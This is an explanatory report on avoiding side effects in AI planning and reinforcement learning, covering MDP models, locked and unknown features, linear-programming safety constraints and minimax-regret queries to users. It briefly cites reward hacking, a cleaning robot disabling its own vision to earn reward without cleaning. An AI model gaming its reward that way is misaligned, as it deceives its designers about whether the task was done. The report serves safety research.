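# Avoiding side effects in AI planning and reinforcement learning: locked features, questions to the user, and whether staying out of forbidden states prevents harm

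## What a side effect is, and how an agent that plans is modelled

Side-effect avoidance is a field of AI safety research. It studies how to keep artificial agents, such as household robots or programs that operate a computer, from changing things unrelated to the task a user gave them. Often the user never mentioned these things, because they did not come to mind or seemed too obvious, but would have objected to the change. The field looks for general methods, so that nobody has to list every unwanted change beforehand.

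The usual example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). An agent has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the agent earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer and breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. A designer who thinks of the vase in time can penalize breaking it, but the agent could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and the list of possible damage has no obvious end. More generally, an agent rewarded for one aspect of a large environment is indifferent to all the others, so it may cause a major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues also expected such disruptions to be bad on average, since the present state of a room or an office may already reflect what people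 want.

### A household as a Markov decision process

Most work on side effects describes the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the agent acts in steps. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) define an MDP by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, a reward function r, a starting state s₀ and a discount factor γ. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the reward for that action in that state. The discount factor, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

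Zhang and colleagues begin with a housekeeping agent that cleans floors, opens doors and may let the cat out. A similar but invented example is a small flat with five features: the agent's position (sixty possible places), the kitchen floor (dirty or clean), the study door (open or closed), the vase in the hall (whole or broken) and the cat (indoors or outdoors). Each feature is a variable, and a state consists of one value for each feature, so the flat has 60 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 960 states. Every further yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states. An MDP whose states are made up of features in this way is a factored MDP.

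The user asks the agent to clean the kitchen floor. The agent earns 50 when the floor is clean and loses 1 for every step, the same scale that Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, used for their small test worlds on a grid. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and its value is the total reward the agent can expect from following it:

V^π = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

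The E stands for an average over all chance outcomes. We set γ to 1, so that late rewards count in full, and compare three policies. The agent can go through the hall in 10 steps, knocking over the vase on the way, which gives 50 − 10 = 40. It can go through the study in 12 steps if the door opens at the first push, or 16 if the door sticks, which happens half the time. This gives an average of ½ × 38 + ½ × 34 = 36. It can also go through the living room in 20 steps, touching neither the vase nor the door, which gives 50 − 20 = 30.

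The best policy is therefore the one that breaks the vase. The vase is one of the model's features, so the model records the breakage, but the reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks. Suppose the designer now remembers the vase and subtracts 20 for breaking it. The hall route drops to 20 and the study route becomes the best, but on that route the agent leaves a door open and the cat can get out.

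An agent can arrive at its policy by planning or by reinforcement learning. An agent that plans knows T and r before it acts, and works out in advance what its policies would earn. A reinforcement learner has to learn about them by acting. Leike and colleagues trained two such learners for a million steps in each of their test worlds. In nearly all of those worlds, one of the two, Rainbow, began by choosing every action at random, and its share of random actions fell to 1% only after 900,000 steps. In a real flat, that much random action would break many vases. The agent of Zhang and colleagues plans, and it knows the complete MDP, including the vases and doors, but nobody has told it which features the user minds it changing.

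This way of modelling an agent is still used beyond grid worlds. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes the decisions of tool-using AI agents with the same kind of process, though mainly for agents that learn by reinforcement.

### Two definitions of a side effect

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define a side effect of a plan as any change to the state that results from carrying out the plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. They make this exact for features that are either true or false. Such a feature is a side effect if it is false at the start, true in the state where the plan ends, and not part of the goal. A change from true to false counts in the same way. On this definition, the agent in the flat has side effects whichever route it takes, because even the long way round leaves it in the kitchen and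 not where it started. The exact version compares only the first and last states, so a door that the agent opens and then shuts does not count.

A companion paper, *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022), defines a side effect as any change in the real world, rather than in the model, that the goal did not prescribe. It uses the real world because a plan may have effects that an inaccurate model fails to predict. Under both definitions, a change can be a side effect even if nobody minds it.

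*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) defines a negative side effect as an undesired effect that an agent's actions have in addition to the intended ones. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) expresses this mathematically. It writes N(ζ, E) for the probability that a negative side effect occurs when the agent follows a trajectory ζ, which is a sequence of states and actions, in an environment E. A separate function gives the penalty for the side effect, using a parameter θ for the user's tolerance. The paper's example is an agent that pushes a box across a room and dirties a rug. A user who learns that avoiding the rug would take ten times as long may prefer some dirt.

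An agent can apply the first definition using only its model and its goal, but the resulting list gives the broken vase no more weight than the agent's new position. The second definition identifies the changes that matter, but the agent cannot compute it because N may be unknown to the agent and θ is a fact about the user. The two definitions are easily combined by saying that a side effect is a change that the agent causes and that its goal does not specify, and that it is negative if someone affected would object.

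"Someone affected" includes more than the user. Klassen and colleagues let everyone affected by a change judge it. They give the example of a robot that finishes its plan still holding the screwdriver, which may suit the robot but hinders everyone else who needs one. Amodei and colleagues had noted earlier that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

In their 2022 definition, Saisubramanian and colleagues call negative side effects "unmodeled" as well as undesired. Taken strictly, that would exclude the vase in the flat, since the model contains the vase and lacks only the user's opinion of it. They probably do not mean it so strictly, because they list the method of Zhang and colleagues among the existing approaches to the problem. Still, lacking the user's opinion of the vase is different from lacking the vase itself, because an agent can avoid the vase or ask about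 it only if the vase is in its model.

### Wrong rewards and unsafe learning

Some accidents are cases of reward hacking rather than side effects in this sense. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward whenever it sees no mess, and so may disable its own vision. It then earns a high reward while the floor stays dirty. The agent in the flat does clean the floor, but it causes damage elsewhere. Adding conditions to its goal would fix that, whereas the cleaning robot needs a different reward.

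In unsafe exploration, the reward may be exactly right, but the learner causes harm because it does not yet know what its actions do. For example, it might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out mopping strategies. An agent that plans with a complete and correct model does not need such trials.

Leike and colleagues use two functions to distinguish tests of safe exploration from tests of side effects and of reward hacking (they say "reward gaming"). The agent sees a reward R but not a performance function R*, which measures what the designers want from it. The two functions are identical in tests of safe exploration and differ in the others. In one test where they differ, a box is in the agent's way. R rewards the agent for reaching the goal. R* does too, but it subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, because the agent cannot then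 push it back. In tests where the functions differ, the two learning algorithms did quite well by R and poorly by R*, as Leike and colleagues expected, since neither had any mechanism for dealing with the difference. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by contrast, the reward function represents the designer's own preferences, which makes it closer to R* than to R.

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise suggest several reasons why people give agents incomplete goals. The person may not realise that the robot could hit the vase, may not know that the model has a feature for vases which the goal could mention, or may expect the machine to infer social norms as another human would. Saisubramanian and colleagues go further, arguing that negative side effects can occur even when the objective fits the user's aims. They cite self-driving cars in Boston, programmed to avoid obstacles, that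 stopped for seagulls standing in the street because the cars had no information that edging forward would scare the birds off. The example is odd because the problem was that the cars did too little, but it does show a fault in the agent's knowledge rather than its goal.

### Seven properties of side effects

The same article classifies negative side effects by seven properties. Most of the examples below come from the article, but the shards in the last row were added for this report.

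| Property | Values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | mild to safety-critical | A car drives through a puddle and splashes pedestrians; much worse, a car fails to detect a construction worker's hand signals |
| Reversibility | reversible or irreversible | Fresh paint removes marks on a wall; nothing restores a broken vase |
| Avoidability | avoidable or unavoidable | A car can avoid puddles unless every road to the destination has them |
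| Frequency | common or rare | An agent that pushes boxes over rugs dirties them often where rugs cover most of the floor |
| Stochasticity | deterministic or probabilistic | An agent sometimes slips while pushing a box, and one slip in five scratches the wall |
| Observability | full, partial or none | An agent may or may not have a sensor that registers the scratch |
| Exclusivity | prevents the task or does not | A dirty rug does not stop the box from arriving; shards that block the hall would stop the agent |

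Even when an agent can observe the scratch, it may have no information that anyone minds, and then it has no reason to avoid causing another. As for exclusivity, designers soon notice a side effect that stops the task. Most research concerns side effects that leave the task intact, which are hard to identify at design time. Saisubramanian and colleagues conjecture that many negative side effects are of moderate severity, bad enough to need attention but not bad enough to withdraw the product.

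They also use the properties to sort methods. They say the method of Zhang and colleagues handles side effects that are irreversible, avoidable, deterministic and observable, and that do not interfere with the task. "Deterministic" is too narrow, because T in Zhang and colleagues' definition is a probability, although their worked example leaves out chance for simplicity. The method is limited to avoidable side effects, because a rule against splashing anyone leaves a car no permitted route when all the roads have puddles.

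### The main responses

The simplest approach is to forbid changes. Zhang and colleagues divide features into free ones, which the agent may change, locked ones, which it must not, and unknown ones, which it treats as locked unless the user says otherwise. This can rule out the good routes, or all of them, so their agent may also ask the user about a few of the unknown features. Other researchers allow every action but penalise change, usually by an amount that grows with the distance between the current state and some state chosen for comparison. In the flat, a penalty of 3 for the vase would leave the hall route at 37, still ahead of the study, whereas a prohibition would exclude the hall whatever its reward. But as Amodei and colleagues pointed out, an agent penalised for every departure from the starting state will also resist changes that other people or natural processes cause. Other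 methods try to preserve options. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two of them, relative reachability, which penalises actions that reduce the agent's ability to reach other states, and attainable utility preservation, which penalises actions that substantially change how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. Klassen and colleagues apply the idea to other people and look for plans that leave them able to reach their goals. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers working on agents built on language models have so far mostly considered side effects when evaluating finished agents.

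## Free, locked and unknown features: planning when permission is missing

The idea of giving a planner conditions it must not break goes back at least to the early 1990s. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how a real planning program could obey something like Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of their opening examples, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves the steam roller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software robot (a "softbot") is told to bring disk use below 90% and deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up.

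### Conditions a planner must not disturb

Weld and Etzioni defined two kinds of condition. The stricter is dont-disturb(C), where C is a statement such as "this file exists". Let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the agent's j-th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j and every object that C could be about,

if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ.

The agent does not have to make C true. Suppose the condition is that Gore's files stay closed to other readers, and one of them is already open to everyone. The agent may leave that file open, as long as it doesn't open any others. This definition has the advantage that such conditions never contradict each other, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

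The weaker kind, restore(C), applies only to the state in which the plan ends, so an agent may uncompress a file to search it if it compresses the file again afterwards. A dont-disturb condition overrides the user's request, so a softbot that can free disk space only by deleting protected documents should refuse. A restore condition has lower priority than the request, so the agent leaves a file uncompressed if the task requires it.

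To enforce dont-disturb, the planner checks every effect of an action against every condition before it adds the action to a plan. Suppose the condition is that each document either exists on disk or has a copy on tape, and the planner is considering deleting a paper. Weld and Etzioni give it four possible responses:

- *Disavow*: the effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new damage.
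- *Confront*: the action has this effect only in certain circumstances, and the planner makes sure that they do not arise.
- *Evade*: the planner adds a step that keeps the condition true, here by copying the paper to tape.
- *Refuse*: the planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

The paper does exist at the start, and deleting it always removes it, so only the last two are open to the softbot.

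The planner handles restore conditions less thoroughly. It first finds a plan for the user's goal, then adds clean-up steps, and gives up on any clean-up it can't manage. Weld and Etzioni point out that the planner may therefore choose an action whose mess can't be cleaned up, even when another action would have reached the goal without making a mess.

A user can lock a yes-or-no feature P with two conditions, dont-disturb(P) and dont-disturb(not P). Whichever of P and not P is true at the start must then stay true. Weld and Etzioni write this as a single condition, "P and not P". That seems to be a slip, because a contradiction is never true at the start, so under their definition the condition forbids nothing.

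Their planner accepts any plan that reaches the goal and meets the conditions. They chose this because searching for the best plan may in the worst case mean examining every plan. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, replied to their paper by adding explicit safety constraints to MDPs, where the agent does look for the best policy. They used four types of constraint, which forbid or require certain behaviour, and proved that their algorithm enforces them.

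In Weld and Etzioni's scheme, though, someone has to write each condition, and the agent may change anything the conditions don't cover. If nobody thought to protect the documents, the softbot may delete them.

### Three kinds of feature

Zhang and colleagues reverse this default. Their agent's model divides features into free, locked and unknown, and the agent may change only those it knows to be free. In the flat with the dirty kitchen floor, the agent's position and the floor are free because the task involves changing both. The vase is locked if the user has warned the agent about it. The study door and the cat are unknown.

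The user sorts the same features into only two sets, free and locked. Zhang and colleagues require the agent's knowledge to be consistent with the user's. Writing F for free and L for locked, with A for the agent and U for the user, the condition is

F_A ⊆ F_U and L_A ⊆ L_U.

In words, the agent is right about every feature that it takes to be free or locked for the user, though it may know less than the user does.

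An agent could guess which of the unknown features it may change. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes a 2019 method that guesses from the starting state, on the assumption that this state already reflects what people want. Zhang and colleagues' agent does not guess and can find out only by asking the user.

It follows that the agent never changes a feature that the user considers locked. Everything in the agent's free set is also free for the user, so such a feature must be locked or unknown for the agent, and the agent changes neither kind. This argument uses only the first half of the consistency condition. An agent that wrongly believes the study door is locked will take a needless detour and never ask about the door, but it will do no damage. If it wrongly believes the door is free, it may let the cat out, so the designer should worry most about mistakes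 in the free set. Whether leaving locked features alone is enough to prevent harm depends on further premises, discussed later.

The avoid set contains every state in which at least one locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. It is usually large. The flat has 960 states, and the door, the vase and the cat are all as they started in only 60 × 2 = 120 of them, so the other 840 are forbidden. Permission to open the door would double the permitted states to 240. The agent must stay out of the avoid set at every step, so it may not even open the door and shut it again. However, Zhang and colleagues discuss an extension for features that only need to be back in place by the end.

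### The linear program

The agent now needs the safely-optimal policy, which is Zhang and colleagues' term for the best policy among those that never enter the avoid set. They find it with a linear program, a problem in which the quantity to maximise and the constraints are weighted sums of the variables. Standard software solves such problems. A shorter paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), credits the approach to Eitan Altman's work on constrained MDPs.

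The program has one variable x(s, a) for each pair of a state and an action. This is the pair's occupancy, the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less:

x(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

If γ is 0.9 and the agent is certain to take the action at step 0 and again at step 2, the occupancy is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. The program is then:

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) over all s and a, subject to

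- Σ_a′ x(s′, a′) = γ Σ x(s, a) T(s′ | s, a) + δ(s′, s₀) for every state s′, where the sum on the right runs over all s and a
- x(s, a) = 0 for every state s in the avoid set and every action a
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a

The agent should maximise the value of its policy, because that value counts each reward as many times as the agent can expect to collect it.

The first constraint makes the occupancies consistent with how the agent can move between states. The left side is the number of times the agent acts in s′, and the right side is the number of times it arrives there, plus one if s′ is the starting state (δ is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise). Without this constraint, the solver could assign a huge occupancy to the most rewarding state even if the agent could not reach it. The second constraint rules out visits to forbidden states. The third requires occupancies to be nonnegative.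 Zhang and colleagues do not write it out, but it is part of the standard program, and Cevher (2025) includes it in his lecture slides on reinforcement learning. It matters here because, without it, the solver could offset real visits to a forbidden state with negative ones.

Zero occupancy means that the agent never enters the state. A state's occupancy is the sum, over all steps, of the probability of being in that state at step t multiplied by a positive number γᵗ. None of the terms can be negative, so if the sum is zero, the probability of being in the state is zero at every step. The same holds for every state in the avoid set, so the probability of ever entering any of them is zero.

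The first constraint also prevents the agent from taking any action that has any chance of leading to a forbidden state s′. For s′ the left side is zero, so every term on the right must be zero. Hence x(s, a) is zero whenever T(s′ | s, a) is above zero.

To turn the solution into a policy, the agent divides the occupancy of each action in a state by the state's total occupancy, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains: π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_a′ x(s, a′). For states the agent never visits, this gives zero divided by zero. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) notes that any action will do in such states, since the choice has no effect on the occupancies. That is true as long as the model is correct, but if the agent ends up in a forbidden state anyway, the solution contains no plan for getting out.

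### Five routes to a switch

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with an office. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to turn off a switch as quickly as is safely possible. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and dirties it. The agent can also go in through the open door d1 and leave through the closed door d2. Boxes stand in the way, so it has to move box b1, move box b2, or walk around them all. The user knows whether the boxes contain anything fragile, but the agent does not.

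The agent knows that it may change its position and the switch. The carpet, boxes and doors are unknown features. Zhang and colleagues rank the routes without giving their values, so the values in the table are illustrative and assume a penalty of 1 per step and γ = 1. The last route, which changes only the agent's position and the switch, is also added here. Each of the four features that matter here (carpet, b1, b2 and d2) may be free or locked for the user, which makes 16 possible combinations.

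| Route | Unknown features it changes | Value | Safely optimal when | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | carpet | −4 | the carpet is free | 8 |
| Moving b1, through d2 | b1, d2 | −6 | b1 and d2 are free but the carpet is not | 2 |
| Moving b2, through d2 | b2, d2 | −7 | b2 and d2 are free but the carpet and b1 are not | 1 |
| Around the boxes, through d2 | d2 | −9 | only d2 is free | 1 |
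| The long way round | none | −12 | neither the carpet nor d2 is free | 4 |

At first the agent has no permissions, so it takes the long way round. The linear program requires every state in the avoid set to have zero occupancy. Once the agent has crossed the carpet, the carpet is dirty in every state that follows, so all of those states are in the avoid set. The step onto the carpet must therefore have zero occupancy too. The same reasoning rules out opening d2 and moving either box.

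If the user now frees d2, the agent's best value rises from −12 to −9, and to −6 if the user also frees b1. Permission to move both boxes doesn't raise the value by itself, because the agent still can't get through d2. If the carpet is free, none of the other permissions matter. An agent that can ask only a few questions has to account for these dependencies.

The linear program can become intractable when there are very many states, so Zhang and colleagues mention other ways to impose the prohibition. A designer can remove the unsafe actions from the model, which has the same effect if the designer finds them all. The designer can also subtract a heavy penalty for entering an unsafe state. To keep the agent off the carpet, the penalty must be more than 8. If the agent had only a 1% chance of dirtying the carpet, the penalty would have to be more than 800. With any fixed penalty, the agent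 will take a risk that is small enough, whereas under the linear program it takes none. Approximate methods can handle larger problems, but Zhang and colleagues warn that these may not guarantee safety or optimality.

### The price of caution

The mildest consequence of missing permission is a needless detour. If the user doesn't mind a dirty carpet but the agent doesn't know this, it spends 12 steps on a task that could take 4. If all 16 patterns of permission were equally likely, an agent that never asked would take 5.25 more steps on average than one that knew the user's wishes. Zhang and colleagues add that the detour may surprise the user, who sees the agent walk around a carpet for no apparent reason.

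The linear program sometimes has no solution. Zhang and colleagues list power level among the things an agent generally changes as it works. If nobody has told the agent that it may use up its battery, the battery level counts as an unknown feature, and if even waiting drains the battery, every policy leads into the avoid set. A designer therefore has to declare many trivial features free before the agent can do anything. The program also has no solution if every available action carries even a one-in-a-million risk of changing a locked feature.

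More often the agent can stand still without changing anything. Suppose the office has no long way round, so that every route to the switch dirties the carpet or goes through d2. An agent without permissions can then satisfy every constraint by staying in its corner, and the linear program returns this as the safely-optimal policy. The solver reports success even though the switch stays on, because this is the best of the permitted policies. Zhang and colleagues avoided this situation in their 2018 experiments by keeping the left column and top row of the grid free of carpets, so that the agent always had a safe path to the switch.

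Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, take up the office without a safe path. They call an agent that stays in place "trivially safe" and add a second requirement, that the agent reach the goal. If S_G is the set of goal states, here those in which the switch is off, the new constraint is

Σ x(s, a) ≥ δ_G, over all s in S_G and all actions a.

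Standing still gives the agent zero occupancy in the goal states, so any positive δ_G rules it out. In the office without a safe path, the linear program now has no solution, so the agent must ask for permission. If the program would have no solution even with all the remaining unknown features free, the agent stops and tells the user that it can't do the task safely. In this office, that happens as soon as the carpet and d2 both turn out to be locked. The result is the same refusal that Weld and Etzioni wanted from their softbot.

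The new constraint is fairly weak when outcomes are random. In the experiments, γ is 0.9 and δ_G is 0.1. If the switch stays off once the agent has turned it off, an agent that succeeds after 10 steps has a goal occupancy of about 3.5. A policy that succeeded after 10 steps only one time in thirty would have an occupancy of about 0.12, which is above the threshold. The agent would then count as having a safe policy, although it would nearly always leave the switch on. A designer can raise δ_G, but occupancy depends on both how likely the agent is to succeed and how quickly it does so, so a higher value also excludes policies that are reliable but slow.

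For actions with uncertain results, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a designer can set an upper limit on occupancy in the avoid set instead of requiring it to be zero. This would let the agent accept the one-in-a-million risk, but the argument that every term in the sum must be zero would no longer hold. With γ at 0.9, a single visit at step 44 adds less than 0.01 to the occupancy, so a limit of 0.01 permits a plan that is certain to enter a forbidden state, provided the visit is brief and late enough. A limit may also reward the agent for acting at random. In the office with all five routes, a limit that allows a one-in-four chance of a dirty carpet would let the agent cross the carpet on a randomly chosen quarter of its trips, for an average of −10 instead of −12, even though the user never said it could walk there.

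## Choosing which questions to ask

An agent with few permissions takes needless detours or can't do its task at all. It could ask the user about every unknown feature, but Zhang and colleagues reject this as "unbearably tedious". In their 2018 and 2020 papers, they look for the few questions worth asking in two situations. In the 2018 paper, the agent already has a safe policy, such as taking the long way round the office, and may interrupt the user once to look for a better one. In the 2020 paper, the agent has no safe policy and keeps asking until it finds one or proves that none exists.

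The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues blurs the two. It says the 2018 agent follows its safe policy if it has one, and asks questions, chosen by a regret method, only if it has none. But the regret method needs a safe policy to start from, and Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they could not apply it without one. If an agent built to the survey's description had a safe policy that took the long way round, it would keep using that route and never ask about the carpet.

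### Relevant features

The office has seven unknown features (the carpet, three boxes and three doors), but asking about some of them could never affect what the agent does. Box b3 and door d3 are not in its way. Door d1 is already open, so the agent can walk through without changing it.

To separate the features that matter from those that don't, Zhang and colleagues consider every way in which the user might divide the unknown features into free and locked. A dominating policy is one that is safely optimal under at least one of these divisions. Write Φ_? for the set of unknown features, and Π_Φ for the policies that change nothing in Φ and nothing the agent already knows to be locked. The set of dominating policies is then

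Γ = { argmax V^π over π in Π_Φ : Φ ⊆ Φ_? }.

In the office, the dominating policies are the five routes already described, worth −4 (carpet), −6 (b1 and d2), −7 (b2 and d2), −9 (d2 alone) and −12 (the long way round). A feature is relevant if at least one dominating policy changes it, so the relevant features are the carpet, b1, b2 and d2.

The obvious way to find the dominating policies is to solve the linear program once for each of the 2⁷ = 128 subsets of the unknown features. The DomPolicies algorithm does much less work. It keeps a list of the relevant features found so far, which is empty at first, and locks only subsets of that list, smallest first. Each time it finds a policy, it adds the unknown features that the policy changes to the list. In the office it solves five programs:

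1. With nothing locked, the best route crosses the carpet. The carpet goes on the list.
2. With the carpet locked, the best route moves b1 and goes through d2. Both go on the list.
3. With the carpet and b1 locked, the best route moves b2 and goes through d2. Now b2 goes on the list.
4. With the carpet and d2 locked, only the long way round remains.
5. With the carpet, b1 and b2 locked, the best route goes around the boxes and through d2.

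Four features have 16 subsets, and the algorithm can skip the other 11. For instance, locking b1 alone makes no difference, because the best route with nothing locked doesn't touch b1. In general, suppose the best policy with a set L locked changes only the features in R. Then the algorithm need not solve the program for a larger set that contains L but nothing from R, because the same policy is still allowed and still the best.

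Zhang and colleagues prove that DomPolicies finds the best policy for every set of locked features, even though it only locks features on its own list. Let L be any set of unknown features, and let A be the part of L that is on the final list. The algorithm has found the best policy with A locked. That policy changes no other feature in L, because the algorithm would have added any such feature to the list. The policy is therefore allowed when all of L is locked, and no other allowed policy is better, because locking more features only removes options.

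In the worst case, the number of linear programs still doubles with every relevant feature. The saving depends on most unknown features being irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues report that in their tests, there were often far fewer relevant features than unknown ones.

### Minimax regret

The agent may now ask one query about k relevant features, and the user says of each whether it is free. Let Φq be the features in the query and Φc the features that really are free. The value of the query is the value of the best policy the agent can safely follow afterwards:

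u(Φq, Φc) = max V^π over policies π that change no unknown feature outside Φq ∩ Φc.

Suppose b1 and d2 are free and the agent asks about b1 and the carpet. It learns that it may move b1, but it still can't open d2, so it goes the long way round and u is −12.

Zhang and colleagues judge a query by how much better the agent could have done with a different query of the same size. The agent can't compare queries by their worst outcomes alone, because in the worst case the user has locked everything and every query leaves the agent at −12. They adapted this measure from research on agents that are uncertain about rewards, such as Regan and Boutilier's *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), which used minimax regret to direct questions to the most important parts of the reward function.

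The pairwise maximum regret of asking Φq rather than Φq′ is the largest possible difference between them:

PMR(Φq, Φq′) = max over Φc of [ u(Φq′, Φc) − u(Φq, Φc) ].

The maximum regret of a query compares it with its strongest rival, and the minimax-regret query is the one whose maximum regret is smallest:

MR(Φq) = max over Φq′ of PMR(Φq, Φq′)

Φq* = argmin over Φq of MR(Φq)

We can imagine an adversary who sees the agent's query, then chooses the rival query and the user's wishes to maximize the agent's regret. If the agent asks only about the carpet, the adversary locks the carpet and frees d2. The agent is left with −12, while asking about d2 would have given −9, so the regret is 3. If the agent asks only about d2, the adversary locks d2 and frees the carpet. The agent is again left with −12, while asking about the carpet would have given −4, so the regret is 8. Freeing both would lower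 this regret to 5, because the agent could then take the route through d2. The table gives the results for every query about one or two relevant features.

| Query | Features the adversary frees | Value with the rival query | Value with this query | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carpet | d2 | −9 | −12 | 3 |
| d2, b1 or b2 alone | carpet | −4 | −12 | 8 |
| carpet and d2 | b1, d2 | −6 | −9 | 3 |
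| carpet and b1 | b1, d2 | −6 | −12 | 6 |
| carpet and b2 | b1, d2 | −6 | −12 | 6 |
| any pair without the carpet | carpet | −4 | −12 | 8 |

For k = 1 the agent should ask about the carpet, and for k = 2 about the carpet and d2. Both queries have a maximum regret of 3, because for k = 2 the rival query can also contain two features, which lets the adversary use the route that needs both b1 and d2. Regrets for different values of k are therefore not comparable, and the equal regrets don't show that asking about d2 is useless. If all 16 patterns of permission are equally likely, asking about the carpet alone raises the agent's average value from −12 to −8, and asking about d2 as well raises it to −7.25. An agent that knew all the user's wishes would average −6.75.

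The calculation is easier than the definitions suggest. The adversary has no reason to free a feature that its own route doesn't use, because this can only help the agent. It is enough to go through the dominating policies that change at most k unknown features and, for each, to suppose that exactly those features are free:

MR(Φq) = max over π′ of [ V^π′ − max V^π over policies π that change no unknown feature outside Φq ∩ Φ_rel(π′) ],

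where Φ_rel(π′) is the set of unknown features that π′ changes. For the query about the carpet and d2, the worst π′ is the route that moves b1. It shares only d2 with the query, so the agent gets −9 against −6.

Minimax regret does not account for how likely each answer is. Suppose the agent knew that the carpet had a 5% chance of being free and d2 had a 95% chance. Asking about the carpet would then gain 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 on average, and asking about d2 would gain 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, but the minimax-regret query for k = 1 would still be the carpet. Minimax regret suits an agent that has no idea what its user will say, but an agent with a reasonable guess should use that guess.

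### When the greedy method falls behind

Ten relevant features allow 210 different queries about four of them. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, MMRQ-k, finds a minimax-regret query without evaluating every possible query. In the office with k = 2, it might begin with the carpet and d2. The adversary chooses the route that moves b1, so the algorithm adds b1 to the features under consideration and evaluates the other two pairs from the carpet, d2 and b1. The adversary's choices for these pairs involve no new features, so the search ends after three of the six possible pairs, without considering b2. Zhang and colleagues prove that once the adversary's choices stop adding features to the group, no query that includes a feature outside it can be better than the best query within it.

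MMRQ-k also skips queries that it can show are no better than an earlier one. For the query about the carpet and d2, the adversary replied with a route that needs b1 and d2. A query about the carpet and b2 includes neither b1 nor d2, so the same reply must cause a regret of at least 3.

The main competitor is Chain of Adversaries, a greedy method that Zhang and colleagues adapted from Viappiani and Boutilier's work on recommender systems. It starts with an empty query, finds the route an adversary would choose to cause the most regret, adds that route's features to the query, and repeats until the query is full. In the office example, it chooses the right query, adding the carpet first and then d2. Zhang and colleagues note in the shorter 2018 paper that it is faster than their own algorithm but does not always find the best query.

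On their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues show an example with three carpets and k = 2 in which the greedy query has a maximum regret of 10 and the best query a maximum regret of 1. The following routes reproduce those numbers:

| Carpets the route crosses | Value |
|---|---|
| c1 and c2 | 0 |
| c1 | −1 |
| c3 | −10 |
| none | −20 |

The greedy method uses its whole query on the best route, asking about c1 and c2. If the user locks a feature that route needs, the answers may be of little use. For example, if c1 is locked and c3 is free, the agent gets −20 when it could have had −10. Asking about c1 and c3 instead gives up the chance to use c2, which is worth only 1, but provides an alternative in case c1 is locked.

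Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid to see how much this matters. The agent starts at the bottom left and has to turn off a switch at the top right, moving one cell north, east or north-east at a time. Each trial has ten randomly placed carpets, all unknown features. Entering a carpeted cell carries no penalty, while entering a bare cell carries a random penalty between 0 and 1, so the agent generally prefers the carpets. Before it moves, it may ask one query about k of the carpets.

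They scored each query on a scale from 0, for a minimax-regret query, to 1, for a query that tells the agent nothing useful:

[ MR(Φq) − MR(best query) ] / [ MR(useless query) − MR(best query) ]

On this scale, asking about the carpet and b1 in the office would score (6 − 3) / (8 − 3) = 0.6.

MMRQ-k always found a minimax-regret query. A brute-force search through all queries about relevant features did too, but it slowed so much as k grew that Zhang and colleagues show its computing time only up to k = 3. Chain of Adversaries, a greedy method, often found the best query when k was small but did worse than MMRQ-k as k increased. The gap was widest for k = 4 with ten relevant features. The gap closed when k was close to ten, where even random queries did well because they covered nearly all the carpets. The greedy method therefore does worst when there are many ways to choose a query.

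Zhang and colleagues also gave each feature a probability p of being free and measured average regret. MMRQ-k still did better than the greedy method unless p was extreme. When p was very low, questions rarely helped, whichever method chose them. When p was near 1, the greedy method did about as well as MMRQ-k, because it assumes the user will say yes and the user usually did.

In another variant, the user may allow the agent to open a door only if it shuts the door afterwards. With two questions, the greedy method asks whether d2 is locked and whether the agent must shut it afterwards, while MMRQ-k asks about d2 and the carpet. Shutting the door takes only one extra step, so permission to leave it open is worth much less than permission to cross the carpet.

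### Asking until a safe policy turns up

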